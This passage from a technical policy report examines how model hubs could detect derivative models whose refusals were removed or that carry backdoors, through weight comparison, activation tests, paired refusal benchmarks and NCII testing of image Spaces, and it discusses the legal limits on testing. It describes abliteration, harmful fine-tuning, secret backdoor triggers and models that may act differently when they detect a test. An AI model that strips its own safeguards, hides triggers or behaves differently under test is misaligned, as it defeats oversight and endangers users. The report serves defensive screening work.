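None of these rules clearly requires a hub to compare a derivative with its base, so screening for general loss of refusal would be voluntary. The duties that apply in advance cover particular kinds of illegal material, and a hub could meet many of them with written conditions, keyword searches and a working system for reports.

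### How screening creates knowledge

Because a hub's legal duties depend so much on what it knows, it may hesitate to test the models it hosts. Suppose Hugging Face tests an image model and finds that it undresses people on request. The company could truthfully say before the test that it knew nothing about this model, but now it has evidence that the model may be illegal in the EU. If it leaves the model online, a court could treat the test result as proof that it knew. Under British law, the duty to take down illegal content explicitly applies however the service became aware of it.

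EU law removes part of this disincentive. A host does not lose its protection merely because it carries out voluntary checks in good faith. The Court of Justice similarly held in a 2021 case about YouTube that using software to look for copyright infringement did not by itself give the company knowledge of everything on its site. But neither rule protects a hub that finds something illegal and leaves it online.

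In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, in part because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling made it seem safer for services not to review posts at all, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to solve this problem. In 1997 a federal appeals court decided in *Zeran v. America Online* that Section 230 protected even a service that had been notified of a defamatory post. An American hub that screens models therefore takes on little extra risk from ordinary civil claims, although what it learns from screening can still matter in a federal criminal case.

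In Australia, the duty in section 15(4) applies when a hub learns that someone has used a model to make illegal material. A high compliance score shows only that someone could do this, so it would not trigger that duty. But the same score might show that the uploader failed to take appropriate steps to reduce the risk, and the hub would then have to enforce its terms under section 13(5). A score averaged over many subjects would be weak evidence of that failure, while a result showing that the model gives detailed instructions for a terrorist attack would be much stronger.

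It is unsettled whether a hub "knows" a result that software has produced but no employee has read. A hub would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty, especially if it displayed the score publicly on the model's page. It should decide in advance who will review results and how quickly. If a test flagged 1% of some 2,800 new models a day, staff would have 28 new cases to review daily, in addition to the backlog. Testing the whole hub before hiring reviewers would leave the company with thousands of documented problems and no staff to deal with them.

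A hub gets limited protection from not knowing about a dangerous model, because users and researchers can tell it. Hugging Face received the AI Forensics findings before publication, and it could have received a formal notice about any of the models they identified the same day. A hub that screens has some control over when it learns about a dangerous model and can prepare its response.

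## Tracing the base and comparing the weights

A hub has to know which model a derivative came from before it can apply the base model's licence or measure a loss of safety, but uploaders often don't name the base. Researchers can now identify it from the weights with few errors, at least when nobody has tried to hide it. It is much harder to tell from the weights whether the derivative has become less safe.

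### What uploaders declare

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face list a parent model and more than 60% have no documentation. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Laufer and colleagues, who found model cards for 67%. Perhaps the two groups treated empty or automatically generated cards differently. Either way, family trees drawn from declared links leave out many real derivatives.

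Hugging Face doesn't verify the parent that an uploader names, so a stated origin can also be wrong. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes several disputes that outsiders had to investigate. In June 2024 people showed that the Llama3-V project had copied much of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely the weights vary in each layer. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually reach 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

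A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a hub can instantly recognise an exact copy of a file it has already removed. But *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) points out that hashes no longer match once someone quantises the model or converts it to another format.

### Finding the base from the weights

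Developers start training a new model with random weights, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning changes those weights only slightly. Horwitz and colleagues add that fine-tuning leaves a model's neurons, its small computing units, in the same order. A hub can therefore compare a derivative's weights one by one with those of a possible base.

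*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) rebuilds whole family trees of models from their weights. Its method measures the distance between the weights of each pair of models, then links the closest ones. Distance alone can't show which of two models is the parent, because it is the same in both directions. The method assumes the researcher already knows whether each model comes from a stage of general or specialised training. A hub also has each model's upload date, which usually shows which one is the parent.

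Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, is closer to what a hub would need. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with seven billion weights, instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes without specialised hardware. It samples weights at the same positions in every model and calculates how closely the samples match, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. It combines this score with three other comparisons, including the layer-by-layer pattern used in the Pangu dispute, to estimate the probability that one model derives from the other.

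The tool's makers tested it on 15 models whose publishers had documented their origins, and compared each with eight possible bases. They excluded two of the 15 from scoring in advance because of known limitations. The tool identified the right parent for the other 13 and made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated families. That result is compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 3%, which would matter on a hub with millions of models. The makers designed the tool to name no parent when the evidence is weak, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed one.

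At two minutes each, 2,800 new models a day would take 93 hours of scanning, which four machines could handle. A hundred machines could get through a backlog of three million in about six weeks. The hub might scan faster, since it wouldn't have to fetch the files over the internet. But it would need a larger reference collection than the tool's 37 base models, and that collection should include known uncensored models so the hub can recognise their descendants too.

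Two models can be related even if neither is derived from the other, as with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba trained in similar ways. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes such siblings from derivatives by comparing how the overall size of the weights rises and falls from layer to layer. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches its curve to match the other's. Across more than 110 pairs, similarity scores were highest for models that shared a base, lower for siblings and lowest for unrelated models.

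A tester can also trace a model from its outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave a derivative and its suspected parent random openings with no obvious continuation and counted how often both chose the same next word or part of a word. They then compared the derivative with unrelated models in the same way. Suppose the derivative agrees with the suspected parent on 45% of the openings and with no unrelated model on more than 25%. The test reports a family link if that gap is too large to be chance.

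On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. The largest of these models had four billion weights, so the results may not hold for bigger ones. The test requires running the models, which makes it a poor first choice for a hub that already stores the weights. However, it works even when the two models' weights can't be lined up.

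### The weight difference

Once the hub has the base, it can subtract. A language model contains hundreds of tables of weights, called matrices. If W is one matrix in the base and W′ is the same matrix in the derivative, the weight difference is

ΔW = W′ − W.

Take a matrix with only four weights:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, row 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Base, row 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Derivative, row 1 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
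| Derivative, row 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The difference is 0.2 and 0.4 in the first row, and 0.1 and 0.2 in the second. Its size is the square root of the sum of the squares of these four numbers, which is 0.5. The same calculation for the base gives 5, so fine-tuning has changed this matrix by 10% of its original size.

Repeating this for every matrix shows the hub where the model changed. If someone trained only certain layers, such as the middle ones, ΔW is zero everywhere else.

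In the example, the second row of the difference is exactly half the first, so one column (2 and 1) multiplied by one row (0.1 and 0.2) produces all four numbers. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of such column-and-row pairs needed to produce it, so this difference has rank one, while a matrix that needs 16 pairs has rank 16. Singular value decomposition is a standard calculation that finds these pairs and sorts them by their singular values, which measure how much each pair contributes.

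An adapter can change a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with few numbers because its update, ΔW, has low rank. At rank 16, the adapter stores 16 columns and 16 rows of 4,096 numbers each. That is 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries. When the user loads the adapter, the software multiplies the columns by the rows to produce a full ΔW that can alter every entry, so a small file doesn't necessarily make a small change. Because the upload already contains ΔW in compact form, a hub doesn't have to subtract the base weights to find it.

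A useful summary of a change is the share that its strongest pair accounts for. This share is the square of the largest singular value divided by the sum of the squares of all the singular values. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the share is 9/11, or 82%. For a change with 16 equally strong pairs, it is about 6%.

### Size and harm

The size of a change to the weights doesn't show whether it is dangerous. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending models against abliteration, explains that the technique needs only a single edit to the weights. Teaching a model to translate into a new language may take millions of sentences and change far more of the weights without making it any less safe.

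Experiments confirm that size is a weak signal. AUROC, a common score for detectors, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful model above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tried to use the size of ΔW alone to pick out models trained to comply with harmful requests, and scored between 0.64 and 0.74. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for adapters with backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Detection by size scored between 0.57 and 0.61 on these adapters.

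A hub also can't tell how much safety a model lost just from knowing how its maker altered it. The abliterated Llama that Han and Takahashi tested lost far less safety than Aegis-SFT-DPO, another derivative of the same base, which lost 14.2 points.

### Detecting removed refusals

The pattern of a change is more informative than its size. Abliteration tends to leave a very concentrated ΔW, because it suppresses one or a few directions in the model's internal calculations. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) used the strongest pair's share of ΔW, averaged over the middle layers, as one sign of tampering.

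This share can't show what the edit did. Hurtado also examined an abliterated model that someone had retrained to refuse again. Its refusal rate had risen from 12% to 100%, yet its weight difference looked just as suspicious. A hub that relied on this share alone would also flag models that had been made safer.

Hurtado therefore added a second sign, based on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. In a safety-trained model, harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different activations. Hurtado measured that gap in the derivative and divided it by the gap in the base. A result near 1 suggests that the refusal mechanism is intact, and a result near 0 suggests that someone has removed it.

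The test set had 57 models without working refusals and 37 harmless derivatives, from four model families. To simulate a hub receiving a model from a new family, Hurtado set the threshold on three families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each family. The last row gives the results of Messenger's method, which also compares activations with a trusted base, on almost the same models.

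| Evidence used | Uncensored models detected | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 72% | 11% |
| Activations | 83% | 27% |
| Both | 90% | 11% |
| Messenger's comparison | 42% | 20% |

Combining the two signs works because each catches models that the other misses. The activation test can miss models made with tools that suppress several directions at once, but their ΔW is still concentrated. The 11% false alarm rate is based on only 37 harmless models, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

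The method doesn't need exactly the right base. When Hurtado compared an abliterated version of Qwen3 with the model from before instruction training, instead of its immediate base, the share fell from 100% to 77%, which was still enough to detect the abliteration. But the base must be intact, so the hub has to choose it and not simply accept the one the uploader names.

Some uncensored models show no sign of lost safety in their activations. Messenger examined 14 models and correctly classified ten. One of the failures was DarkIdol, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 that complied with 97% of harmful requests. Its activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts as clearly as those of a safe model. It could apparently still recognise harmful requests but had learned to answer them anyway.

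### Comparing a change with known examples

Bao and colleagues instead looked at what the change resembles. From each base, they trained one set of reference models to comply with harmful requests, one to refuse them, and one to do ordinary work such as mathematics and programming. They averaged the weight differences within each set, used the complying average as the harmful one, and combined the other two into a harmless average. For an unknown derivative, they found the mixture of the harmful and harmless averages that came closest to its ΔW. The score is the harmful average's share of that mixture, so 0.6 harmful and 0.2 harmless gives 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

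This method, TRACE, reached an AUROC of between 0.91 and 1.00 on the same tests in which size did badly. In the most convincing test, the researchers trained pairs of models on identical prompts and changed only the answers, so that one model learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE separated them with an AUROC of 0.99, so its score reflects what the model learned to do, and not just whether the training data contained harmful text. Attacks also tended to succeed more often on models with higher scores.

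These controlled experiments mostly used 100 training examples per model. In a larger test with 10,000 varied examples, the scores still closely followed the share of harmful training on the two bases with reported results. A hub would have to train reference models for every base it wanted to cover, with four to eight in each set for reliable results. That is practical for the few dozen bases with the most derivatives, but not for every model on the site.

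TRACE is also unsuited to detecting accidental loss of safety. It counts ordinary fine-tuning as harmless by definition, so it would probably give a low score to a recipe model that had lost its refusals. It does poorly on kinds of harm that its references don't cover, scoring 0.23 on models with backdoors, which is worse than guessing. Adding backdoored references raised that score only to 0.72.

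Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did much better on backdoors by training a detector specifically for them. For each adapter, they calculated five statistics from ΔW in each of four matrices, including the share of the strongest pair and how evenly the rest of the change was spread. They trained the detector on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models, and it correctly classified all 100 new adapters per base.

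Real uploads would be harder to screen than the test adapters. All the adapters in the main test had rank 16 and altered the same layer, and the backdoored ones in the final test used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training. The method's big advantage is that it never runs the model, so a hub could apply it to every new adapter with little computation.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weight difference to monitor a model while it runs. They take the 20 strongest directions of change from each of two matrices in every layer and record the range of activations that normal conversations produce along them. A prompt that falls outside this range raises a warning. In eight of nine test setups, the method flagged at least 93% of the responses to a backdoor trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably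 because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary conversations.

They also tested models whose developers had tried to make them forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or hazardous biology. The method detected between 36% and 95% of the conversations about the forgotten subject, depending on the model. It suits an inference host better than a hub, because the host sees every prompt and the hub sees none once the user has downloaded the model. When Bao and colleagues adapted it to assess models from their weights alone, it scored only 0.57 to 0.66.

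### Merged, quantised and restructured models

All these methods are easiest to apply when a derivative has one parent and shares its structure, but this isn't true of many models on a hub.

If someone averages two fine-tunes of the same base and one of them is abliterated, the merged model's ΔW is half of the abliteration plus half of the other fine-tune's changes. The suspicious pattern is still there, but it is weaker and mixed with unrelated changes. Harmless merges can also cause false alarms. Hurtado's combined test flagged two of nine harmless merges and three of 26 ordinary fine-tunes, although these numbers are too small to show that merges are flagged more often.

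A hub can sometimes estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merge. Because most merging methods roughly average the weights, Bin Adil and Aamir could search for the proportions that best reproduced a merged model from its suspected parents. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, they estimated shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, compared with the maker's published 36%, 34% and 30%. If one parent is a known uncensored model, the hub can use this method to estimate its share of the merge. The method works only if the hub already has the right candidate parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses part of that problem with a statistical test designed to identify all of a model's ancestors instead of the single best match. Its benchmark covered 455 models from Hugging Face.

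Quantisation adds small rounding errors throughout ΔW, which hardly affect the search for a base. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. But at 4 bits or fewer, rounding errors can be as large as the changes from a light fine-tune, and modelDNA can't always distinguish the two. Hurtado's harmless models included no quantised ones, so the 11% false-alarm rate may not apply to them. This gap is serious because many openly uncensored models come as GGUF files, which are mostly quantised.

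If the maker has changed the number or size of the layers, the hub may not be able to subtract the parent's weights. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, has 48 layers, while its parent has 32. modelDNA detected the mismatch but did not identify a parent. Output tests and the layer curves of Chen and colleagues can compare models of different depths, but they only suggest that the models are related and don't produce a ΔW.

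Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, leaves no link between their weights. A weight comparison would therefore trace DeepSeek's version of Qwen-14B to Qwen, but not to the larger DeepSeek model from which it learned much of its behaviour.

### Choosing which models to test first

Weight comparison is too unreliable to justify blocking a model. Suppose 0.4% of 2,800 daily uploads, or about 11 models, have had their refusals removed. That was roughly the share of models on Hugging Face that were openly uncensored in 2025. At Hurtado's rates, the combined test would catch ten of them and flag about 307 harmless models, so only 3% of the flags would be correct.

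The same figures look much better if a flag only moves a model up the queue for behavioural testing. The hub would find ten of the 11 by testing 317 models instead of 2,800. The first check is also faster. Messenger's scan of activations took 10 to 40 seconds per model, and running just 20 harmful prompts took another two to three minutes. The hub could further reduce the work by starting with the flagged models that people download most.

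Grouping near-copies would save more testing. If 20 accounts upload quantised copies of one abliterated model, the hub can recognise them as a family, test one thoroughly and give the others a short check in case quantisation has changed their behaviour. If it decides to restrict the model, it can find the other copies by comparing weights, even if they have different names.

A queue built this way would favour models whose refusals were removed on purpose, because most of these detectors look for signs of deliberate edits or harmful training. To find ordinary fine-tunes that have lost their refusals by accident, the hub would also have to test a random sample of unflagged models.

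## Testing a derivative's behaviour against its base

When a derivative reaches the front of the testing queue, the hub runs it and its base on the same unsafe prompts and counts how many each model fulfils. It then runs both on harmless prompts to see whether the derivative refuses more of them than its base does. The results can change with the choice of prompts, the settings and the model that scores the answers.

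### Choosing the prompts

A hub can start from a published set of unsafe requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used SORRY-Bench, which has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The categories include insults, death threats, terrorism, financial crime and unqualified medical advice.

A hub that chose prompts by the harm an answer could do would not use all 440. For example, one category covers promoting political beliefs. When Fraser and colleagues ran the prompts on models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, OpenAI warned them that their account was generating political campaign text. They dropped the ten prompts they thought had triggered the warning and used the other 430.

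People should read every prompt before it goes into the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful. They checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with only 78.

The hub could use XSTest for harmless prompts. It has 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast.

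### Running and scoring both models

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 a model always takes the most likely word, so it should give the same answer every time. Fraser and colleagues regard 0.7 as more realistic, and recommend testing at all the settings that users can choose.

The hub also has to give both models the same system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and the same template for marking where each turn of the conversation begins, since both can change how often a model refuses. If the derivative needs its own template, the hub can run the base with both templates to measure how much the template changes the refusal rate.

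Comparing a 4-bit quantised derivative with its full-precision base shows how much safety its users have lost in total. To find how much of that loss came from the fine-tuning, testers also need to compare the derivative with a 4-bit copy of the base.

A judge model then scores the answers. SORRY-Bench includes one, a version of Mistral-7B trained on 2,640 answers labelled by people. It marks a request as fulfilled if the answer gives substantial, direct help. Its agreement with human labels was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

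### Comparing prompt by prompt

Suppose the base fulfils 44 of the 440 unsafe requests and the derivative fulfils 88. The compliance rate has risen from 10% to 20%, a regression of 10 percentage points. Lining up the two models' answers to each prompt gives more detail:

| | Derivative fulfils | Derivative refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base fulfils | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| Base refuses | 60 | 336 | 396 |
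| Total | 88 | 352 | 440 |

Both models did the same thing on 364 prompts, so the evidence of a change comes from the other 76. The derivative fulfilled 60 of these that the base had refused, and refused 16 that the base had fulfilled.

McNemar's test measures how surprising that split would be if the models were equally safe overall. Each changed answer would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the hub would expect about 38 in each direction. The gap between the two counts would typically be around √76, or 8.7. The actual gap is 44, about five times as large. Squaring that ratio gives McNemar's statistic:

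(60 − 16)² / (60 + 16) = 1,936 / 76 = 25.5.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 25.5 less than once in a million tests.

The statistic shows that the rise is very unlikely to be luck, but not how large it is. For that, the hub needs a confidence interval. The standard error, which measures how much the 10-point result would typically vary from one set of prompts to another, is

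√(76 − 44²/440) / 440 = 0.019, or 1.9 points.

The true rise on prompts of this kind is probably between 6.2 and 13.8 points. This is the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result.

If the hub treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, the interval would be only slightly wider, at 5.3 to 14.7. The greater advantage of pairing is that staff can read just the 76 pairs of answers that changed instead of all 440.

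An average over 440 prompts can hide a serious loss in one subject, and ten prompts per category are too few to test each category separately. Even if every change went in the same direction, at least six of the ten answers would have to change for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time. A hub worried about malware needs far more than ten malware prompts to test for that loss.

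The same calculation works for over-refusal. If the derivative refuses 30 of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the base answered, and answers five that the base refused, its refusal rate has risen by 10 percentage points and McNemar's statistic is 25²/35, or 17.9.

### How much the scores vary

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a safety score can vary even when the training data stay the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on versions of Alpaca and a similar collection, Dolly, that had no safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. These runs and some further experiments produced 150 models, which they tested on SORRY-Bench. They ran the main tests at temperatures of both 0 and 0.7.

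Fine-tuning on either collection made both models fulfil substantially more unsafe requests, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

That nine-point gap is almost as large as the whole regression in the worked example. Part of it may be a real difference in safety rather than measurement error, because models trained with different seeds have different weights. So a hub can't test one fine-tune and assume that another made with the same data and settings is equally safe. An uploader whose model narrowly failed could also retrain it with a new seed and try again.

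The hub has to account for randomness in a single model's answers. When Fraser and colleagues tested models five times each at temperature 0.7, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for their bases. One fine-tuned Llama model, asked to write something cruel about Asian students, scolded the user in one run and produced a xenophobic attack in another.

The effect of temperature also varied by model family. The Llama models fulfilled more requests on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. A hub therefore can't test only at 0 and apply a standard correction for higher temperatures.

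The best remedy is to run each prompt several times. With five runs, the hub might find that the base fulfils a request once and the derivative four times. It can then average these differences over all the prompts. It should not treat each model's 2,200 answers as separate tests, because the five answers to one prompt are closely related and the confidence interval would come out too narrow.

The hub can also run the base twice and compare the answers. If 20 answers change between the two runs, then 20 changes in a derivative, split evenly between the two directions, are not unusual.

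### Mistakes by the judge

A judge with the same error rates on both models only slightly distorts the measured difference between them. Suppose it marks 3% of refusals as fulfilled and 5% of fulfilled requests as refused. A base that truly fulfils 10% of requests would score 12.2%, and a derivative that truly fulfils 20% would score 21.4%. The measured regression would be 9.2 points instead of 10.

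Mistakes do much more harm when the judge makes them more often on one model than on the other. Suppose both models truly fulfil 10% of requests, but the judge misclassifies 3% of the base's refusals and 14% of the derivative's as fulfilled requests. The test would show a false regression of nearly 10 percentage points. This could easily happen, because fine-tuning often changes how a model writes, and a judge may misclassify refusals written in an unfamiliar style.

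Han and Takahashi used three judges and took the majority verdict. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. In practice the improvement is probably smaller, since language models tend to misread the same answers. People still need to check the changed answers before the hub acts on them.

Even when a judge correctly finds that a model complied, the answer may not be harmful. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a mother-in-law. Llama replied with a vague remark about the economy and Mistral with a list of abuse, but the judge marked both answers as fulfilling the request. A separate tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave Llama's answer 0.04 and Mistral's 0.90. The equivalent check for malware would be to test whether the code works.

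### Broken models

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that its safety score means very little. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and yes/no questions about short texts. They then tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four published sets and scored the responses with SORRY-Bench's judge and Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe.

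Training on multiple-choice questions led some models to answer unsafe requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe. The harmfulness rate of the four-billion-parameter Qwen model was 27.0% before fine-tuning and 48.7% in the version that did best on the science questions. For the larger Qwen model, the rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Some of the increase may be real, but single-letter answers are unlikely to help anyone commit a crime.

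Another judge might reasonably mark the same answers as safe, and the broken model would then pass. Lost ability can also look like caution when the model still writes clearly. The cybersecurity fine-tune that did so well on Han and Takahashi's cyber misuse tests scored almost 10 points worse than its base on general knowledge and reasoning. Its apparent improvement may therefore be partly because it had become worse at hacking, rather than less willing to help.

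The same data show why a hub can't simply exclude every model that has lost some ability. All seven actual fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B did worse than the base on general tasks. Six lost more than five points, while the abliterated model, whose maker had removed its refusals on purpose, lost only 1.9. A rule that excluded damaged models would therefore remove most ordinary fine-tunes and keep the abliterated one.

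The hub can report ability alongside safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. High perplexity suggests that the answers are garbled and that a person should read them. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format that the derivative was trained to use, such as multiple choice. The base would have to answer the rewritten prompts too, because other researchers have found that multiple-choice questions can get models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

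Even with coherent models, the choice of test or judge could reverse the result. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a much lower harmfulness rate than its base on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on another set of harmful prompts. As the smallest Llama model was trained for longer on Alpaca, its harmfulness fell according to Llama Guard, but its compliance rose according to the SORRY-Bench judge.

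Two studies from Canada's National Research Council reached different conclusions about longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests stayed high or kept rising, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually fell at first and then recovered. The choice of judge may help explain the difference, since the first study relied on the SORRY-Bench judge and the second mainly on Llama Guard, but the studies also used different models and data.

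A hub should choose its prompts, judge and settings before it tests any derivative, and publish its method. If it chose them afterwards, it could probably find a combination that almost any derivative it disliked would fail.

### What a pass rules out

Passing the test means that the hub found no regression on these prompts, under these settings. A pass is more reassuring when the test uses more prompts. Suppose a derivative newly fulfils 14 of 440 requests and newly refuses ten. Its compliance rate has risen by 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.1, so it is unlikely to have regressed by more than about three points. With only 50 prompts, four newly fulfilled and two newly refused, the interval would run from about −6 to 14 points. That derivative would also pass a test for a statistically significant change, but it could have regressed by more than 10 points.

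A pass also doesn't cover requests the hub didn't try. Both Canadian studies tested only in English, and Fraser and colleagues left out SORRY-Bench's reworded versions of each request, which use other writing styles and persuasion techniques. A derivative might refuse a request in plain English but comply when it is reworded or written in Arabic. It might also behave differently when it detects a test.

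### Testing Spaces for undressing

A model's ability to make sexual images of real people needs an absolute test instead of a comparison with its base. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes the prototype that AI Forensics built in August to find out which of Hugging Face's image-editing Spaces can make this non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

The system has to check the edited picture with both image-recognition software, which looks for nudity or other sexual content, and face-comparison software, which measures whether the person still resembles the one in the original. The face comparison is necessary because a nude picture of someone who no longer looks like the original person is not an intimate image of that person.

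Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 83% of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending on Hugging Face used Gradio, a toolkit for building demos that usually lets other programs operate them too. One testing program can therefore send a picture and a request to most of these Spaces without a person clicking through each page, though about nine of the 55 would need another method. The figure is their reply to critics who had argued that Hugging Face couldn't moderate Spaces because each one runs its maker's own code.

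The face comparison depends on a threshold that Bouchaud and Faddoul admit is arbitrary. A threshold that is too strict will miss edits that slightly alter the face, while one that is too loose will flag pictures that effectively show someone else. A nudity detector also misses some abuse, such as edits that put a clothed woman in a sexual pose. The system can't test tools that make sexual images of a celebrity from a name alone, because there is no original picture to compare. That gap may matter less than it seems, since 96% of the requests for sexual images in AI Forensics' earlier experiment involved people who were not public figures.

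Bouchaud and Faddoul report that the prototype found "multiple" Spaces that could undress people, but they give no error rates and don't say how many Spaces they tested. The prototype shows that automatic testing is possible, but not that it is accurate enough to justify removing Spaces without human review. Hugging Face could measure the prototype's accuracy by having staff check a few hundred flagged and unflagged Spaces.

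Repeating the test matters here too, because a Space that undresses the person in 30% of attempts will pass a single test 70% of the time, but will pass ten in a row only about 3% of the time. The tester can use an AI-generated picture of an adult, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did in July, so that no real person is undressed.

### Why child abuse imagery is different

This kind of test cannot be used for child abuse imagery, because a model that failed it would have produced illegal material. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that making or possessing AI-generated images of this kind is already a crime in the UK. Testers could break the law even if they created an image by accident, according to *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and works to have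 them removed.

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, acknowledges that the law was preventing companies from checking their own safeguards. Parliament responded with a "technology testing defence", which became law in April 2026 and lets ministers make regulations protecting authorised testers from prosecution. The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw it, and the regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions.

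The defence applies only after ministers have made the regulations, with Parliament's approval, and authorised the tester. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. It doesn't mention hubs, but a hub could presumably apply. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) describes a planned expert group that would help keep the testing secure, prevent leaks of illegal images and support the researchers, who might find the work distressing.

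A hub might do better to send suspicious models to an outside specialist, as Hugging Face relies on Protect AI to scan for malicious code. In its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation offers to help audit models before and after release.

Keeping a suspicious model for testing carries a legal risk. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which was not yet in force in August 2026, creates an offence of possessing or supplying a child abuse image generator. A host is exempt if it didn't know what it was storing when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly on finding out. A hub that keeps the model to investigate would need a separate defence, which requires it to prove that it acted to prevent or detect crime. That defence applies to possessing or supplying the generator, so it doesn't by itself permit anyone to generate images.

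American law is also a serious obstacle. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess a sexual image that is indistinguishable from a photograph of a real child, even if a computer made it, and as of 2025 it had no general exception for safety testing. Someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police has a narrow defence to a possession charge, but an automated test could easily produce hundreds. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on some entirely virtual images, but testers can't safely rely on that ruling, because a model trained on real abuse images might reproduce a real victim's face.

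Researchers are therefore looking for ways to examine an image model without generating pictures. In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose combining several signs that someone has fine-tuned a model on illegal images. They would examine the model's weights, how it represents words, and the process by which it turns random noise into a picture. The method also has to work when a model's maker has disguised the prompts that produce abuse images, for example by using an innocent word as a code. They have not yet tested the combined method in controlled experiments.

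A simpler indirect test would check separately whether a model can draw naked adults and clothed children, because a model that can do both may be able to combine them. But many general-purpose image models can probably do both, so the result wouldn't show that anyone had adapted a model for abuse.

If the uploader has shared the training data, the hub can get stronger evidence by comparing the files' hashes with those of known abuse images. Once an authorised tester has confirmed that a model produces abuse images, the hub can identify copies of it by their weights without another test.

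## Deciding what to do with a flagged model

When a problem is rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms, so a hub shouldn't automatically act against every model that fails. How far it should go depends on how likely the flag is to be right, how much work it takes to check, and how much harm a response would prevent.

### How many flags would be right

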